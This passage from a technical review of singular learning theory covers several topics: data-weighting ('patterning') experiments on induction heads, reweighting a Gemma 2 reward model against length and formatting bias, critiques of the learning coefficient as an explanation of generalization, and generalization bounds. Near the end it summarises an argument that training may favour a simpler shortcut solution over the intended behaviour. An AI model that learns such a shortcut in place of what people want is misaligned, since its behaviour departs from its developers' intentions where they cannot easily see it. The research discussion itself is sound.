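In their other retraining experiment, on induction heads, they trained a language model with 3 million parameters several times, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. Each time, they quadrupled the loss on repeated pairs during a different 500-step window. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed or prevented them, while extra weight in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. In the unaltered run, the Bayesian influence between repeated pairs had already begun to fall rapidly before the windows in which extra weight made the heads form earlier.

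This is good evidence that timing matters, although with only one run per window, some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment is also relevant to patterning, because Lee and colleagues needed only a simple rule that finds repeated pairs, not susceptibilities, to choose tokens that speed up the circuit.

### Would ordinary gradients do?

The covariance formula behind patterning holds for regular models as well as singular ones, and it does not contain λ. Elliott and Murfet (2026) point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that when the measured quantities are losses on individual examples, the susceptibilities are Bayesian influence functions, which approach classical influence functions in regular models with plenty of data. SLT gives a reason to expect the local posterior to reflect internal structure, and a reason to sample from it instead of inverting the Hessian,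 which is not invertible in singular models.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, obtained similar control over induction heads without SLT. They used the classical influence function with an approximate inverse Hessian, restricted it to the weights of a single head, and replaced the test loss with a score for how well the head performs its function. They applied this method to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads appear.

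Removing the most influential training samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had little effect. The influential samples were often highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML. Artificial text with the same patterns raised the induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. Networks trained with samples removed or duplicated eventually reached scores similar to those of normal networks, so the samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

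Chen and colleagues also found that influential samples were spread evenly over training, and that samples from earlier or later steps worked when moved into the critical window. This shows only that the useful kind of text stays the same. It doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who varied when the network received the extra weight.

So a gradient-based method is enough for induction heads. Nobody seems to have run the comparison for the bracket task. The comparison would involve choosing strings with classical influence functions, adding the same number of them, and again counting how many of 100 networks learn each rule.

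### A model with nine billion parameters

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) later applied patterning to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice*. They built a reward model, a network that scores answers and that developers use to train chat assistants. They started from Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained it on about 75,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

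RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures this bias with pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in Easy pairs, the reverse is true in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. The researchers measured how each training pair affected the expected loss on each group. They then solved for weights on the training pairs that would lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrained with five random seeds. A second version also split each group by five kinds of task, giving 15 losses.

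| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2, a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weights from 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weights from 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, the model became less biased but no better at judging content (Normal column). It also became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Patterning had given little weight to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer, and restoring their normal weight removed about two-thirds of this decline. The version with 15 losses mostly avoided the problem but did worse on RewardBench 2.

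Wang and colleagues compared patterning with a simpler reweighting based only on the difference in length between the two answers. The simpler method overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2 than patterning did. This shows that patterning did more than penalize length, but they did not compare it with weights from classical influence functions. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard pairs in a different model, against 14.2 for patterning. Measuring the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

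The experiment is a weaker test of SLT than the bracket task, because it involved no LLC and no known pair of competing solutions. The weights also changed far more than the linear equation assumes, and the researchers say the theory does not guarantee that the calculated direction stays useful for changes this large. About 5% of the weights were negative, which they handled by swapping which answer counted as better. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test.

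They then reused the weights from the three-loss version to train other models without measuring new susceptibilities. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The transfer within the Gemma family reduces the compute needed for patterning. It also suggests that the weights reflect properties of the training pairs at least as much as the geometry around one network's solution.

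## Does the learning coefficient explain generalization?

For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the expected error on new examples is about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A small λ would therefore explain good predictions, but the small λ itself needs an explanation. Since 2023, critics have argued that SLT cannot provide one, because λ depends on how a model's parameters encode its functions. They say SLT has to assume the preference for simple functions that it is supposed to explain.

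### A polynomial with too many parameters

The critics' example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess that f(x) = 1. The model instead favors x⁴, because its constant term is a product of five parameters, which is close to zero much more often than the single parameter that multiplies x⁴. If every parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the constant term has a 51% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, compared with 1% for the coefficient of x⁴.

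With enough data to determine all five coefficients, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient then contributes ½ to λ, whether it is a product or a single parameter and whether or not its true value is zero. So λ is 5/2 for all five functions, as for an ordinary polynomial with five coefficients, and the critics were not quite right to conclude that x⁴ has the lowest λ. The multiplicity m does differ: it is 11 when the truth is x⁴ and 7 when it is the constant. The complexity penalty is therefore smaller for x⁴ than for the constant by 4 log log n, or about 8.9 with 10,000 examples.

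λ itself differs between functions if we replace each product in the example with a power of one parameter, so that the coefficients are θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵. Then λ is 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. The objection therefore stands, since a model can have its lowest λ at a function that isn't simple in the ordinary sense.

SLT's defenders reply that λ measures how many extra bits a learner needs, inside a given model, to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. They say it was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function by itself. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, does not involve a particular model. The defenders think SLT comes close to explaining how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalize at all, but they concede that it does not explain why neural networks, among all such models, do so on real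 data.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the polynomial gets its strange ranking because λ takes the parameterization into account, so critics can't use the example to show that SLT ignores the parameterization. He considers λ/n a satisfying result about generalization, comparable to classical capacity bounds but for the average case instead of the worst. On this account, SLT describes Bayesian prediction in large samples, while most deep learning researchers want to understand SGD on limited data.

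### From programs to networks and back

One way to answer the critics would be to prove that functions with short programs have low λ in neural networks. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a result in the opposite direction. A string's Solomonoff probability is the probability that a universal computer, given random bits as its program, produces output that begins with that string. It is high if a short program can produce the string. Some of these programs are samplers, which draw parameters from a prior and then generate data from the resulting model.

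Troiani and Murfet construct a sampler that specifies its parameters more precisely as it goes, so that its log probability for the t-th example differs from the Bayesian model's by at most 1/t². These errors add up to less than π²/6, however many examples there are. The sampler's probability for any data set is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian model's.

It follows that minus the logarithm of the Solomonoff probability is at most the free energy plus a constant that accounts for describing the model. So λ log n appears in an upper bound on the length of a description of the data. The polynomial example is still an objection to λ, because although a strange model takes longer to describe, the polynomial takes only one line. The theorem also shows only that data with low free energy under the model have short programs. Answering the critics requires the converse, that data with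 short programs have low free energy under the model.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, conjectures a version of that converse. If true, a Bayesian learner using a neural network would predict about as well as any short, fast program, apart from a fixed penalty for simulating a general-purpose computer on the network. Bushnaq expects the conjecture to be false for arbitrary architectures, since families of polynomials would count as architectures. It may hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq found even that case harder to prove than expected.

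### Freedom that only some functions have

Another reply to the critics is that polynomials are a bad stand-in for networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears from the output. The hidden kink can then move along the line, as far as the next kink, without changing any prediction. This freedom exists only at parameters where pieces line up, and those parameters give simpler functions. Murfet called this kind of freedom interesting in his interview with Filan.

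The contrast with the polynomial is less sharp than this reply suggests. Two parameters with a fixed nonzero product lie on a hyperbola, but if their product is zero they lie on a cross, so the polynomial also has extra freedom only at some parameters. That freedom happens to be greatest when the constant term is zero. It matters more whether the extra freedom belongs to functions that predict well.

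There is an argument that the learning coefficient λ often does explain generalization in neural networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and we fit it with four. The spare unit can copy another unit's input weights and take over any share of that unit's output, or it can output nothing, which leaves its input weights free. If the data need all four units, neither freedom exists. Nagayasu and Watanabe make this idea precise with an upper bound on λ that depends on the size of the smallest ReLU network that produces the true function.

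The argument assumes that a small network generates the data, and critics object that this amounts to assuming that the network's inductive bias matches the world. The objection is fair, but the assumption is at least definite enough to test on a particular data set. Mathematicians are also far from knowing λ for the networks people use. Kurumadani notes that broadly applicable formulas are largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions.

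### Does SLT add anything to counting parameters?

The critics would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly. Each function takes up some share of parameter space. If training resembles drawing parameters at random until they fit the data, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest, it will mostly find functions with large shares.

By a counting argument, complex functions cannot have large shares unless the map is complicated. Anyone who knows the map can identify a function with share V using about log₂(1/V) bits. So if a function's shortest description is 100 bits long, its share is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times a constant that depends on the length of the map's description.

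This is only an upper bound, so a simple function may have a tiny share too. The bound also holds for ordinary polynomials, which can fit a few points and have large errors between them. Explaining why networks do better would require showing that they give large shares to the simple functions that matter in practice. Experiments suggest that they do, but the counting argument does not prove it. The alternative therefore depends on an empirical premise about architectures, much as SLT does.

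Other sceptics accept Watanabe's theorems but doubt that they add anything useful to this older argument. If the model is f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and the right answer is always zero, the perfect parameters form a cross, and SLT shows that the posterior concentrates near the crossing. But every point on the cross computes the same function, so someone who only wants to predict the network's behaviour may not care where on the cross its parameters lie.

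One answer is that training stops a little short of a perfect fit, and small errors in the weights change the slope less at the crossing. If both weights are 0.1 too large, the slope is 0.01 at the crossing, but 0.11 at the point where one weight should be zero and the other 1.

The gathering is slow, however. Among parameters in the square from −1 to 1 with K = θ₁²θ₂² below 1/n, the share with both weights within 0.1 of zero is 42% with a million examples and 55% with 100 million. The gathering also depends on the loss being analytic. With the loss min(|θ₁|, |θ₂|), which has the same cross of perfect fits, that share stays near 10% however much data there is.

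SLT does add a dependence on n. Counting parameter settings at a fixed precision gives each function one weight regardless of n, whereas the λ log n term tracks how the balance shifts, as data accumulate, between a more accurate solution and one that occupies more parameter volume. Chen and colleagues needed this dependence to predict when the hexagon would overtake the pentagon in their toy network.

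### Almost singular is not singular

The formula that predicts such a shift holds for a fixed model as the data grow without limit. Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the formula holds for every model beyond some sample size, though for a network with many parameters that size could in the worst case be exponentially large. Vaintrob acknowledges that worst cases are often unrepresentative, so Vaintrob's argument depends more on the formula's further requirement that the loss be exactly singular.

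If K = w⁴, λ is ¼. Adding 0.001w² raises λ to ½, as would any positive multiple of w², however small. But ¼ remains a good approximation when there are few enough examples. Near ε = 1/n, V(ε) shrinks with an exponent of 0.26 for 10,000 examples, 0.36 for a million and 0.50 for 100 million.

Almost any small change to a loss has this effect, because it gives the flat directions some curvature. Such changes are common in real networks, whose units only approximate the functions of an idealized circuit and whose weights are stored with limited precision. The only flat directions sure to remain are those built into the architecture, such as the ones that come from rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit.

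Vaintrob's most damaging example is learning a matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Suppose the thin matrices are 100×50 and 50×100, the input components are uncorrelated, and the inputs and noise have variance 1. Then K is half the sum of the squared errors in the product's entries. Empirically, the i-th singular value of a real network's weight matrix is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Let the true matrix have exactly 50 nonzero singular values, following this pattern with α = 0.5.

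The reduced-rank formula gives a low λ only if some singular values are exactly zero, so to use it we have to treat every value after the r-th as zero. Keeping the r-th value reduces the loss by 1/(2r) and increases λ by 25 to 38. The last column of the table gives the number of examples, n, at which the total reduction in loss equals the increase in λ log n.

| Values kept, r | r-th value | Next value | λ | Examples needed |
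|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 2,225 | 460 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.302 | 2,550 | 6,100 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 3,047 | 15,200 |
| 50 | 0.141 | – | 3,750 | 25,400 |

A single λ can describe learning over a range of sample sizes only if, throughout that range, there is enough data to detect the first r values but far too little to detect the next one. With a power law, the next value is nearly as large, so λ keeps rising until there is enough data to detect all 50. The only singularity left is then the freedom to change one thin matrix and cancel the change in the other. That freedom accounts for 2,500 of the 10,000 weights, so λ is half of the remaining 7,500, or 3,750, which is what ordinary parameter counting gives.

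The neglected values are also substantial in total. Those after the tenth make up 35% of the sum of squares here, and would make up 56% with α = 0.3.

This is a rough calculation, because it treats every cutoff as a separate solution. Vaintrob compared the singular prediction with an exact Bayesian formula and reports that the prediction gets even the growth of the free energy with n wrong, though the post does not set out the mathematics. Vaintrob also mentions that the objection may not hold, because the singular values that matter most may not follow the power law, or because factorizing a matrix may be a poor model of learning in general. However, the measurements on Pythia-1B agree with the example, since the curvatures that Ji and colleagues found had no gap either.

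### Sound measurements without the theorem

Vaintrob does not reject the experiments, but he calls the estimated LLC a heat capacity. Physicists define free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility for any system that fluctuates at a given temperature. In the LLC estimator, 1/(nβ) plays the role of temperature and the rise in loss plays the role of energy. The estimated LLC is the energy divided by the temperature. This quantity exists whether or not the loss has a singularity.

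SLT also predicts that this ratio settles to a constant as the temperature falls, and that the constant equals the volume exponent. Vaintrob believes the ratio does not settle, even approximately, in the range where researchers measure it. Bushnaq is more optimistic and writes that the main theorems hold quite well for finite data in practice.

If Vaintrob is right, most of the interpretability results survive. The covariance formula for susceptibilities holds for any posterior, so susceptibilities still pick out the induction heads that Baker and colleagues found. But nobody could use Watanabe's theorem to predict error on new data from an estimated LLC, which is a necessary step in linking circuits to generalization. Vaintrob hopes that singularities will turn out to matter in a smaller set of variables than the weights. Chen and Murfet's result that estimates ignore weak patterns in the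 data is a step toward this, though a power law has no natural cutoff between weak and strong patterns.

### A bound for any training method

A theorem published in November 2026 does not assume a Bayesian learner. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) start with the Hessian of the population loss at a local minimum and prove that its rank, the number of curved directions, is at most 2λ. Near the minimum, we can choose coordinates in which the loss is a sum of squares, one for each curved direction, plus a remainder that is never negative. Adding the remainder can only shrink the set of parameters with low loss, so λ is at least half the number of squares.

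They then bound the covering number, the smallest number of reference functions needed so that every function near the solution is within a given distance of one of them. From this they derive a bound on the population loss R(w) in terms of the training loss R_S(w). For every w within a distance δ of a perfect solution w₀, with high probability,

R(w) ≤ R_S(w) + 96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here λ is the LLC at w₀, and L, B and C are constants that depend on the solution. A smaller margin η makes the bound less certain to hold. The bound applies to any network that ends up in the neighbourhood, including one trained with SGD. It does not explicitly contain the number of parameters.

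The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic and that the model can match the best possible predictor exactly. Vaintrob doubts that real networks have exact solutions of this kind. The theorem also assumes that the trained network ends up close to such a solution, but does not show that it will. The term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows, so the bound never reaches zero for a neighbourhood of fixed size.

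The bound is numerically very loose. One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples is a linear network with 26 weights, three inputs and ten outputs, with λ = 7 at one of its solutions. If we set L and B to 1, the square-root term takes about 13 million examples to fall to 0.1.

The proof does not show that λ is a better measure than curvature, either. It first obtains a bound with the Hessian rank in the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is larger. At one solution of the same linear network, the rank is 12 and 2λ is 14. So when λ reflects something that curvature does not, using λ makes the bound worse.

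That network also shows why a low λ alone cannot identify the better predictor. Muta and Imaizumi calculate λ at three settings of the weights and get 7, 10.5 and 7, but all three settings compute the same function, so their error on new data is identical.

Muta and Imaizumi's experiments check only the inequality between rank and λ. They did not train any networks or measure a gap between training and test error. The inequality holds in the linear networks, where both sides are known. In small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, the estimated LLC roughly bounds the number of large curvatures. The ReLU results do not clearly support the inequality, as one might expect for a loss that isn't analytic.

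### The missing comparison

The most direct test would be to train many networks on one task, estimate each one's LLC from the training data alone, and see whether it predicts how much worse the network does on new data than on the training data. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would need to control for curvature, which takes less compute to measure and often changes along with the LLC.

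The grokking experiments come closest to showing that the learning coefficient explains generalization. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from training data alone, yet it tracked the onset of generalization within a run. But the LLC also grew with network width, so ranking the networks by final LLC would have suggested that the widest would generalize worst, when all of them eventually generalized.

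Even in theory, the gap depends on the singular fluctuation ν rather than λ, so ν is the quantity to correlate with it. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets ν as the curvature of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature. It therefore measures how strongly the posterior fluctuates, while λ sets how fast the free energy grows with the amount of data. A good test would estimate both ν and λ, from the same sampling chains if possible.

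### Outside the training distribution

These results all concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data, but in practice people often care how a network behaves on other inputs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained transformers on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Every training string obeys two rules: the counts are equal, and no a follows a b.

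They then gave the networks openings such as `abaa`, which break the ordering rule. The completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random starts. Two further models, one trained with an extra loss on helpful examples and one with an extra loss on misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings.

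More training data of the same kind would not help, because such openings have probability zero in the training distribution and so contribute nothing to the population loss. Rare inputs contribute very little. If a network loses 10 nats on one input in a million, its average loss rises by 0.00001. If handling those inputs correctly raises λ by 5, then, leaving out the constants, the posterior favours a network that gets them wrong until n reaches about 8 million.

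*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour through its training data, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or human preferences. Even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that the intended solution has the lowest population loss, the trade-off between loss and λ means that the posterior may prefer a simpler shortcut solution until there are enough data. For example, if the shortcut's loss is 5 nats higher on one example in 10,000, and the intended solution's LLC is higher by 1,000, the posterior prefers the shortcut until there are about 35 million examples.

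Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the intended solution to be the more complex one, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that works on most training examples needs fewer effective parameters. They add that pruning or compressing a model before deployment may push it further towards the simpler solution.

This is a proof of concept, not a forecast. It assumes that SGD moves through solutions during training roughly as the posterior does when data accumulate. In the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the order of the solutions fit that assumption but the timing did not. The proof of concept also assumes that what people would call a shortcut has a lower LLC than the behaviour they want. The polynomial example shows that we can't take this for granted, because either may have the lower LLC. In the regression task, ridge had the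 lower estimated LLC and was the solution that worked on new tasks. But in the bracket task, two rules fitted every training string, and nothing in the strings showed which was intended.

Bushnaq shows how much a statistical guarantee has to change to cover new kinds of input. Choose any reference parameter w*, and let C be log₂(1/V), where V is the share of the prior whose log probabilities are within ε of the reference's on every possible input. Then, over any sequence of N inputs, the Bayesian learner's total expected loss, in bits, exceeds the reference's by at most

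C + Nε

The inputs can come from any source, and the source can change halfway through. The proof keeps only the parameters close to the reference. These make up a share V of the prior, and their loss on each example is at most ε higher than the reference's.

The drawback of Bushnaq's bound comes from its definition of V. SLT averages errors over the training distribution, so a weight that matters only for inputs absent from training adds nothing to λ. In Bushnaq's bound, that weight still has to be right, which makes V smaller and C larger. Someone who can rule out certain inputs in advance can exclude them from the definition of V and get a tighter bound.

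The learner in this bound also sees the correct answer after every prediction and updates on it. If the inputs change, its first predictions on the new ones may be badly wrong, and the bound limits only how many bits it loses before it adapts. A network gets no such corrections once training stops.
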